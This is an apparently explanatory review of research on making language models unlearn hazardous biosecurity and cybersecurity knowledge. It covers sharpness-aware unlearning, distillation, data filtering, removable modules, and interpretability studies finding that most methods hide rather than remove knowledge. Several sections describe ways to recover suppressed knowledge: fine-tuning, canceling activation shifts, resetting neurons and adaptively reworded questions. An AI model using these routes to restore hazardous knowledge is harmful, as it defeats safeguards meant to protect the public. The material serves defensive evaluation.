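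Here ℓ_r is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and λ sets how much it counts. The forget penalty ℓ_f is low when the model predicts the forget set badly, so it falls as the forget-set loss rises. The attacker wants to raise ℓ_f by changing the model weights. The developer therefore wants weights at which the model still predicts the forget set badly after any small change the attacker makes.

The attacker's best short step follows the gradient of ℓ_f, and taking it raises the penalty by about ρ times the gradient's length. The developer is thus minimizing approximately

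ℓ_f(w) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(w)‖

Suppose one set of weights has a penalty of 1.0 and a gradient of length 50, and another has a penalty of 1.2 and a gradient of length 10. With ρ = 0.01, adding ρ times the gradient length to the penalty gives 1.5 for the first set and 1.3 for the second. Sharpness-aware unlearning minimizes this sum, so it would favor the second set, while ordinary unlearning minimizes only the penalty and would favor the first.

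Minimizing the total involves curvature because the derivative of the gradient's length is Hv, where H is the Hessian of the forget penalty and v is the unit vector along the gradient. It therefore tends to flatten the penalty in the direction that an attacker would take first. K-FADE measures curvature on the retain set to plan a step, whereas this method tries to reduce the curvature of the forget penalty where unlearning ends. Its usual implementation, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), does not compute H. At each step, it moves the weights to the attacker's best nearby point, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights.

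Fan and colleagues added SAM to negative preference optimization (NPO) and used the combination to make Zephyr-7B unlearn WMDP's biosecurity texts. They also tried a version that penalizes curvature explicitly. The table gives accuracy on the biosecurity questions, on which the original model scored about 64%.

| Method | Before relearning | After one pass through 20 forget-set texts | After three passes through 20 texts | After one pass through 60 texts | MMLU before relearning |
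|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO with curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 48% | 57% | 43% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% | 42% |

SAM slowed relearning substantially and blocked most of it when the model was fine-tuned on only 20 texts. With 60 texts, however, the model regained about three-quarters of what it had lost. SAM also helped against jailbreaks and against fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as news articles and arithmetic problems. It beat the explicit curvature penalty against each of these attacks, so flatness may be only part of the reason it works. The large drop in MMLU from Zephyr-7B's original 58% comes mostly from NPO.

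Other tests have been less favorable. Xiao and colleagues found that SAM's benefit varied between settings and often came with a loss of general ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that its protection weakened considerably with longer relearning. These findings may be consistent with Fan and colleagues' results, because SAM trains the model to withstand weight changes up to length ρ, and long fine-tuning can move the weights much further. Increasing ρ tenfold doesn't solve this, because Fan and colleagues found that it interfered with the unlearning itself.

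### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues asked whether a model could retain knowledge after unlearning even if its outputs showed no sign of it. They chose Korean as the ability to remove. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's token probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable.

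After unlearning, the bilingual model behaved on Korean text like an oracle model that had never learned the language. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean, the unlearned model picked it up much faster than the oracle. The same happened with models trained to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Unlearning can therefore suppress an ability almost perfectly in a model's outputs and still leave it in the weights. A high forget quality score on TOFU doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone from the weights either, because that score also compares outputs.

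But a model with random initial weights, given the same training on the oracle's outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and here it passed on only what the outputs revealed. Developers seldom have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with models unlearned by standard methods, including RMU and gradient difference. The distilled copies resisted relearning far better than the unlearned models they imitated, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data. The copies were weaker when the unlearned model was itself poor, as RMU's was for arithmetic.

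Distilling into random weights requires about as much computation as training a new model. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues start from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random weights

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives a small amount of noise. The copy then trains on the unlearned model's outputs until it has regained at least 95% of its performance on the retain set. More damage makes the model more resistant to relearning but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, this method, UNDO, matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining required. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the text for distillation can be unlabeled.

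Korean and multiplication are much easier to separate from the rest of a model's abilities than hazardous biology. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with milder damage, shrinking every weight by a quarter. This slowed relearning in biosecurity and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to short training, as their distillation text amounted to 0.015% of the pretraining data. A company that already distills its large models into smaller ones for sale could unlearn before distilling and gain this resistance with little extra computation.

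### Filtering the pretraining data

A model that never reads a hazardous document has no knowledge of it to recover, although it can still learn the subject later. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. The paper also found that filtering and Circuit Breakers complement each other. According to *The Open-Weight Problem*, a later summary, the models had 6.9 billion weights and scored near chance on tests of hazardous biology.

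The filters in *Deep Ignorance* also removed a significant amount of harmless text, but the models kept most of the unfiltered model's performance. If a developer is about to pretrain a model anyway, the main drawbacks of filtering are the work of sorting the documents and the loss of some useful ones. A developer who already has a finished model would have to repeat the entire pretraining run, the expense that unlearning is meant to avoid.

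Filtering has been less durable in models trained on biological sequences. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* tested such models' knowledge of viruses, including mutation effects and virulence. Fine-tuning could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases. Simple classifiers could also extract some dual-use information from the internal activations of models that had not been fine-tuned.

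One possible reason is that viruses share biochemical patterns with organisms that remain in the training data. A model could then learn much of what it needs without seeing viral genomes, and a little new data would supply the rest. A model can't work out an isolated fact, such as the date of a historical event, from related material in this way, so the effects of filtering should last longer for such facts than for abilities that build on related material. Language models trained on ordinary biology may be similarly vulnerable in subjects where general principles matter more than specialized details.

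### GRAM: training knowledge into removable modules

Filtering produces one model with fixed abilities, so a company has to pretrain twice to give vaccine researchers a version that understands virology and everyone else a version that doesn't. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a method for getting both versions from a single pretraining run. Anthropic developed it with the research firm AE Studio.

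GRAM adds neurons to every layer of a transformer and divides them into modules, one for each dual-use subject. The model trains as usual on general text. On virology text, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but training updates only the virology module. Virology knowledge therefore collects in that module, and deleting the module removes it. Maini, Mozer and colleagues used a similar arrangement earlier in image classifiers.

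Anthropic tested GRAM on a mixture of web text, code and scientific papers. The model had four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Turning the modules on or off in different combinations gives 16 versions of the model from one training run. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering that subject's text out of the training data, and didn't reduce general performance. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on a small amount of text from a deleted subject, it resisted relearning about as well as a model trained on filtered data. For comparison, they also tested an unlearning method applied after training, which fine-tuning easily reversed.

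GRAM performed as well as filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and recovering the deleted knowledge became relatively harder as the models grew. These are small models, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions or carry out tasks. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

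GRAM saves computation only for a company that would otherwise train several filtered models. Developers also have to know during training which texts belong to which subject, so the method cannot help with a finished model or a danger that nobody foresaw. Nor can it confine knowledge to a module if the model also learns that knowledge from general text. For example, the general weights still learn from ordinary programming code, so a model without its cybersecurity module may keep much of the skill needed for hacking.

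## Inspecting unlearned models for knowledge that remains

A relearning test trains the unlearned model before questioning it, so some of the knowledge that returns may have come from the new training text. Inspecting the model without training it further avoids this problem. Researchers can compare the probabilities behind its answers, study its activations, or temporarily alter those activations to see whether a blocked answer returns. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) examined eight methods on WMDP using the models' written output, their raw token scores and classifiers trained on their activations.

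In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, in which they studied public models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity texts. They concluded that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". The methods included K-FADE, which uses curvature to limit its side effects. The Chinese technology news outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) reported the detailed figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

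### Choosing a letter and ranking the answers

WMDP is usually scored by showing a model four options labeled A to D and checking which letter it gives the highest probability. A correct response requires the model to contain the relevant knowledge, match it to an option and produce the letter, and unlearning can lower the score by disrupting any of these. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers.

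Suppose a question asks which port encrypted web traffic uses, and the options are 443, 80, 22 and 25. After unlearning, a model gives the letter A a probability of 70% whatever the question. If each letter is correct equally often, the model scores 25%, the same as guessing. Without the letters, the same model might give "443" a probability of 2%, "80" 0.5% and the other two 0.1% each, with the rest going to gibberish. It would almost never state the correct answer, but it still ranks it above the other three options.

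According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 models ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A model that had lost the knowledge completely should do this on about a quarter of those questions, or somewhat more if the wording or general computing knowledge helps it guess. Testing a model pretrained without text about hacking would show how much more, but the filters in *Deep Ignorance* targeted biology.

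The ranking also depends on how researchers compare answers of different lengths. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens corrects for this but can change which answer ranks first.

### A disturbance triggered by the topic

Shone and Dunlap then looked for the internal changes that lowered the models' scores, focusing on neurons in the feed-forward layers. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that a transformer passes from layer to layer. Researchers can therefore compare what a neuron contributes before and after unlearning.

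They found two main mechanisms. In one, text about cybersecurity sets off a disturbance that disrupts the model's later calculations, while the model processes other text normally. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. 新智元 reports that the methods that looked most successful on the letter test worked this way.

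K-FADE and another method, CUT, shifted the models' activations in one shared direction on cybersecurity questions. When Shone and Dunlap canceled that shift, the correct answer ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%. Canceling a single direction could hardly supply the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the information must still have been in the weights.

This result also suggests that the count of 14 models is too low. If the percentages refer to questions the models had answered correctly before unlearning, the K-FADE and CUT models were below half, so they were not among the 14. They would seem to have lost most of the knowledge if judged by the ranking test alone.

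K-FADE's formula may encourage this kind of disturbance. Suppose an input pattern v has a strength of 10 in text about hacking and 0.1 in retained text. Adding the rank-one component 0.5 × uvᵀ to a weight matrix would then shift the output by 5 on hacking text but only 0.05 on retained text. Because McKinney and colleagues measure curvature only on the retain set, this direction would look flat, and K-FADE would take a long step along it. The new component would have almost no effect except on text about the unlearned topic.

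This explanation is a guess based on the formula, and the effect doesn't require curvature. Any method that penalizes changes on retained text can favor a change that only the forget set activates. RMU, which doesn't use curvature, is designed to make such a change.

### How shallow is RMU?

An informal investigation in 2024 had already found that much of RMU's effect came from such a disturbance. In Zephyr-7B, RMU added a large, fixed vector to the residual stream whenever the prompt was about a hazardous subject. Stopping the model from writing along that vector's direction made its answers coherent again and recovered about 71% of the accuracy lost on WMDP's biosecurity questions and about 45% of that lost on its cybersecurity questions.

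The remaining loss could mean that RMU had removed some knowledge, or that it had also blocked the knowledge in another way. RMU may have redirected neurons that once helped answer hazardous questions, so that they added noise instead. Canceling the noise would not restore what those neurons had contributed.

Later evidence suggests that most of the knowledge was still there. A 2026 post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, tested six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made to unlearn WMDP's biosecurity texts by a different method. The original model scored 73.2% on the biosecurity questions. The tests included canceling the average shift that unlearning had caused in a model's activations and, separately, fine-tuning the model on GSM8K's arithmetic word problems.

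In the table, ILU is an addition meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning, and IDK-AP trains a model to say it does not know the answer.

| Method | Biosecurity after unlearning | With the shift canceled | After arithmetic training | MMLU before arithmetic training | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 53.9% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.9% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
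| NPO | 26.8% | 56.4% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | No confirmed gain | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 42.1% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | No confirmed gain | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

For RMU, canceling the shift recovered 57% of the lost accuracy, while training on arithmetic word problems recovered 92%. Word problems contain no virology, so the model must have kept most of the knowledge it needed for the virology questions. So if canceling one direction fails to restore an answer, that is weak evidence that the answer is gone.

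The post treats the result for gradient difference as unclear because that model's MMLU score rose along with its biosecurity score, which makes it hard to say whether the unlearning had affected biology in particular. But arithmetic problems don't teach law, history or virology, so the unlearning had evidently blocked much of the model's general knowledge too.

Refusal did not explain the low biosecurity accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU and ILU, the only case in the post that allowed a proper test. Removing the direction that controlled refusals cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to zero, but biosecurity accuracy did not improve. The 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points.

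Higher accuracy also doesn't necessarily make a model useful to an attacker again. The post examined the models' written answers to questions they got right after the shift was canceled. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers, and 47% of those from the version with ILU, gave reasoning that supported the correct choice. The rest contradicted themselves or didn't support it. On questions the models had answered correctly all along, the shares were 63% and 60%, so much of the incoherence came from the unlearning itself. The samples were small, but the results are a reason to test whether a model can explain a recovered fact, not just select it.

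Researchers usually find the shift by comparing the unlearned model with the original. This makes the technique more useful to a developer or an auditor than to an attacker, because an attacker who had the original model would not need to repair the unlearned one. Fine-tuning doesn't require the original model, so it remains the greater danger when a company publishes only the unlearned weights.

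### Suppression near the output

The other mechanism Shone and Dunlap found acts late in the network. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers, but later layers suppressed it just before the output. 新智元 reports that these methods raised the activations of neurons that respond to all kinds of text, by 3 to 50 times in most cases and by several hundred times with TAR.

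Neurons that respond to all text are poorly suited to blocking one subject, because using them to suppress answers about hacking may well disturb answers about cooking too. This could help explain why the NPO model in the biosecurity tests wrote incoherently whatever the prompt, although those tests used different models and a different forget set.

In several of the cybersecurity models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons (roughly one in 10,000) to the activations they had before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Relearning tests had already restored such knowledge through training, but here the researchers also identified some of the neurons that had been blocking it.

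Removing a fact appears to require more extensive changes. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap traced the neurons that help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recall facts. The facts were spread over many neurons, most of which represented related concepts that people could recognize. For 15 of 18 facts, researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model forget, according to 新智元. When they disabled the neurons used to recall Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer.

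A plausible wrong answer from an unlearned model doesn't prove that the fact was removed. A model that had never learned the fact would give such an answer, but so could a model that still stores it, if unlearning only blocked the routes the model normally uses to retrieve it.

The companion piece also shows why precise removal is difficult. One neuron adds the name "John" both when the model is asked about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to weaken the hacking fact would also weaken the Bible fact.

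### Adaptive questions about invented authors

Someone who can see only a model's answers can still reword a question repeatedly until an answer reveals something. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors. They compared six unlearning methods. Two only change the prompt, and their forget quality fell almost to zero as the number of authors grew. The researchers therefore tried to extract information only from models unlearned with the other four, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which fine-tune the weights.

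Several of these methods had a forget quality above 0.91, where 1 is the best possible score. The researchers then had a second language model write questions in eight styles, including role-play and multiple choice, and revise those that failed. Another model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, and an attack counted as a success if the score was above 0.2.

Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 30, 2026) reported a success rate between 72.8% and 84.3%, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. The paper described these findings as a gap between seeming to forget information and resisting its recovery.

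Part of that gap may exist because the forget-quality test is weak. The extraction experiment covered only two authors and 40 questions, and a test on so few questions can miss a real difference. Forget quality also relies on fixed questions and answers, so it does not measure how the model responds after several attempts to get around the unlearning.

The leakage figures are only a rough measure of the share of facts that the models kept, because a threshold of 0.2 can count a partial answer, and a model that had never read about the authors would sometimes guess a birthplace or a genre correctly. When Gupta and colleagues checked ten responses by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict in seven. Still, unlearning lowered the success rate by only 3 to 15 percentage points.

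Ordinary questions in seven other languages produced leakage of only 2.95%. This is weaker evidence of forgetting than it may seem, because nobody revised the questions that failed to draw out the facts. The model had also learned about the authors from English text, and a model of this size may not have been able to state all the facts in Hindi or Japanese even before unlearning.

None of the four methods uses curvature. K-FADE's high forget quality on TOFU does not show how well it would resist adaptive questions.

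### Damage that MMLU misses

WMDP and MMLU are both multiple-choice tests, and their scores can mislead in two ways. A model can choose the wrong letter even though it retains the knowledge needed to answer, as the cybersecurity models did. It can also choose the right letter after losing the ability to write sensible sentences. The NPO model scored 54.6% on MMLU, more than twice the score expected from guessing, but produced incoherent text on every subject.

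A similar problem affects other ways of altering a model. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by adding directions to their activations (*Ghost Hunt*, November 2026). They warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage this does to written answers.

Neither WMDP nor MMLU measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. The original Llama model refused 98% of the requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, while the model unlearned with IDK-AP refused none. The RMU model also refused less often than the original. A developer who relied on these two tests could therefore release a model that scored worse on biology but was more willing to help with fraud or harassment.

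MMLU can also make damage look more permanent than it is, since the model unlearned with gradient difference scored no better than guessing until it was trained on arithmetic.

WMDP is still useful for finding methods that fail outright, since a method that leaves the score at 60% has not suppressed the model's knowledge of the subject. But a low score should be checked against the model's answer rankings and written answers on the same topic. Tests for side effects should include ordinary conversations and harmful requests.

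### A fair control for later learning

A model can resist relearning because unlearning damaged its ability to learn anything new. It would score very well on a relearning test, since fine-tuning would not restore the hazardous knowledge. But fine-tuning would also fail to teach it harmless material, such as a customer's product catalog.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, address this problem in methods that train a model to withstand simulated attacks. Such methods usually include a penalty for changing the model's behavior on retained text, so they need a reference model to compare it with. Let w₀ be the weights after ordinary unlearning, w the weights after the extra defense, and d the change that fine-tuning makes. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning means comparing

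w + d with w₀

This treats everything that the model learned from fine-tuning as damage. Li, Tao and colleagues instead apply the same change to the reference and compare

w + d with w₀ + d

If the defense has changed nothing, w equals w₀ and the difference is exactly zero, however much the model has learned.

For example, suppose an unlearned model gives the right answer to a harmless question a probability of 0.2, and fine-tuning raises this to 0.6. A defended model reaches 0.55 after the same update. It seems badly disturbed when compared with the old reference (0.2), because it has moved by 0.35, but it is only 0.05 away from the updated reference (0.6). A model that could not learn would stay at 0.2, which matches the old reference but falls 0.4 short of the updated one.

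The two models must receive the same recorded weight change. Fine-tuning them separately would change their weights differently, even with the same data, and the researchers would wrongly attribute part of the difference to the defense.

Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU) trains a defended model against the updated reference, then chooses which version to release partly by how well each one learns new tasks in short trials. On TOFU and a second benchmark, FaithUn, UMU reduced relearning from forget-set text by about 30 percentage points on average (30.4 over four underlying methods in the abstract, 28.8 over three in the introduction). It reduced relearning from harmless text by 9.9 points and raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5 points. With the old reference, relearning was about as low, but accuracy on new tasks fell below that of the undefended model.

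The last result is the most useful for judging other methods, because two defenses with nearly the same relearning score differed in how well the model could still learn. A similar check would make the long-lasting forgetting that Sondej and Yang achieved with CIR more convincing. CIR barely changes the loss on ordinary text, so it is less likely to have damaged the model's general ability to learn, but that loss measures what the model can do now, not what it could learn later.

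### Inspecting CIR and Goodfire's edit

Of the methods that 新智元 names, only K-FADE uses curvature, and the finding that it hides knowledge may not extend to methods that use curvature differently. CIR would be a useful comparison because it removes from each update the parts that a single topic-wide trigger would most naturally use. It should therefore be less likely than K-FADE to shift every hazardous question in the same direction. If canceling the average shift in a CIR model restored few answers, that would fit its resistance to relearning. However, CIR might still have blocked each fact separately, which this test would not detect.

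Goodfire's edit only deletes components, so there may be no added disturbance to cancel, and inspecting the edited model requires a different method. The edited model recalls rare facts much less often, but nobody appears to have tested whether it still ranks the right answers first. Researchers could start with harmless facts, such as the names of chief executives, and compare the probability of the correct name with the probabilities of other executives' names before and after the edit.

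Some facts would probably survive the edit. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths, whereas Goodfire's edit changes only three of OLMo-2's 32 layers. The edited model might therefore stop stating a fact but still assign it a higher probability than the alternatives. Comparing it with OLMo-2 models trained without those facts would help to separate remaining knowledge from good guesses. OLMo-2's training data is public, so researchers could find and remove the relevant documents before training the comparison models.
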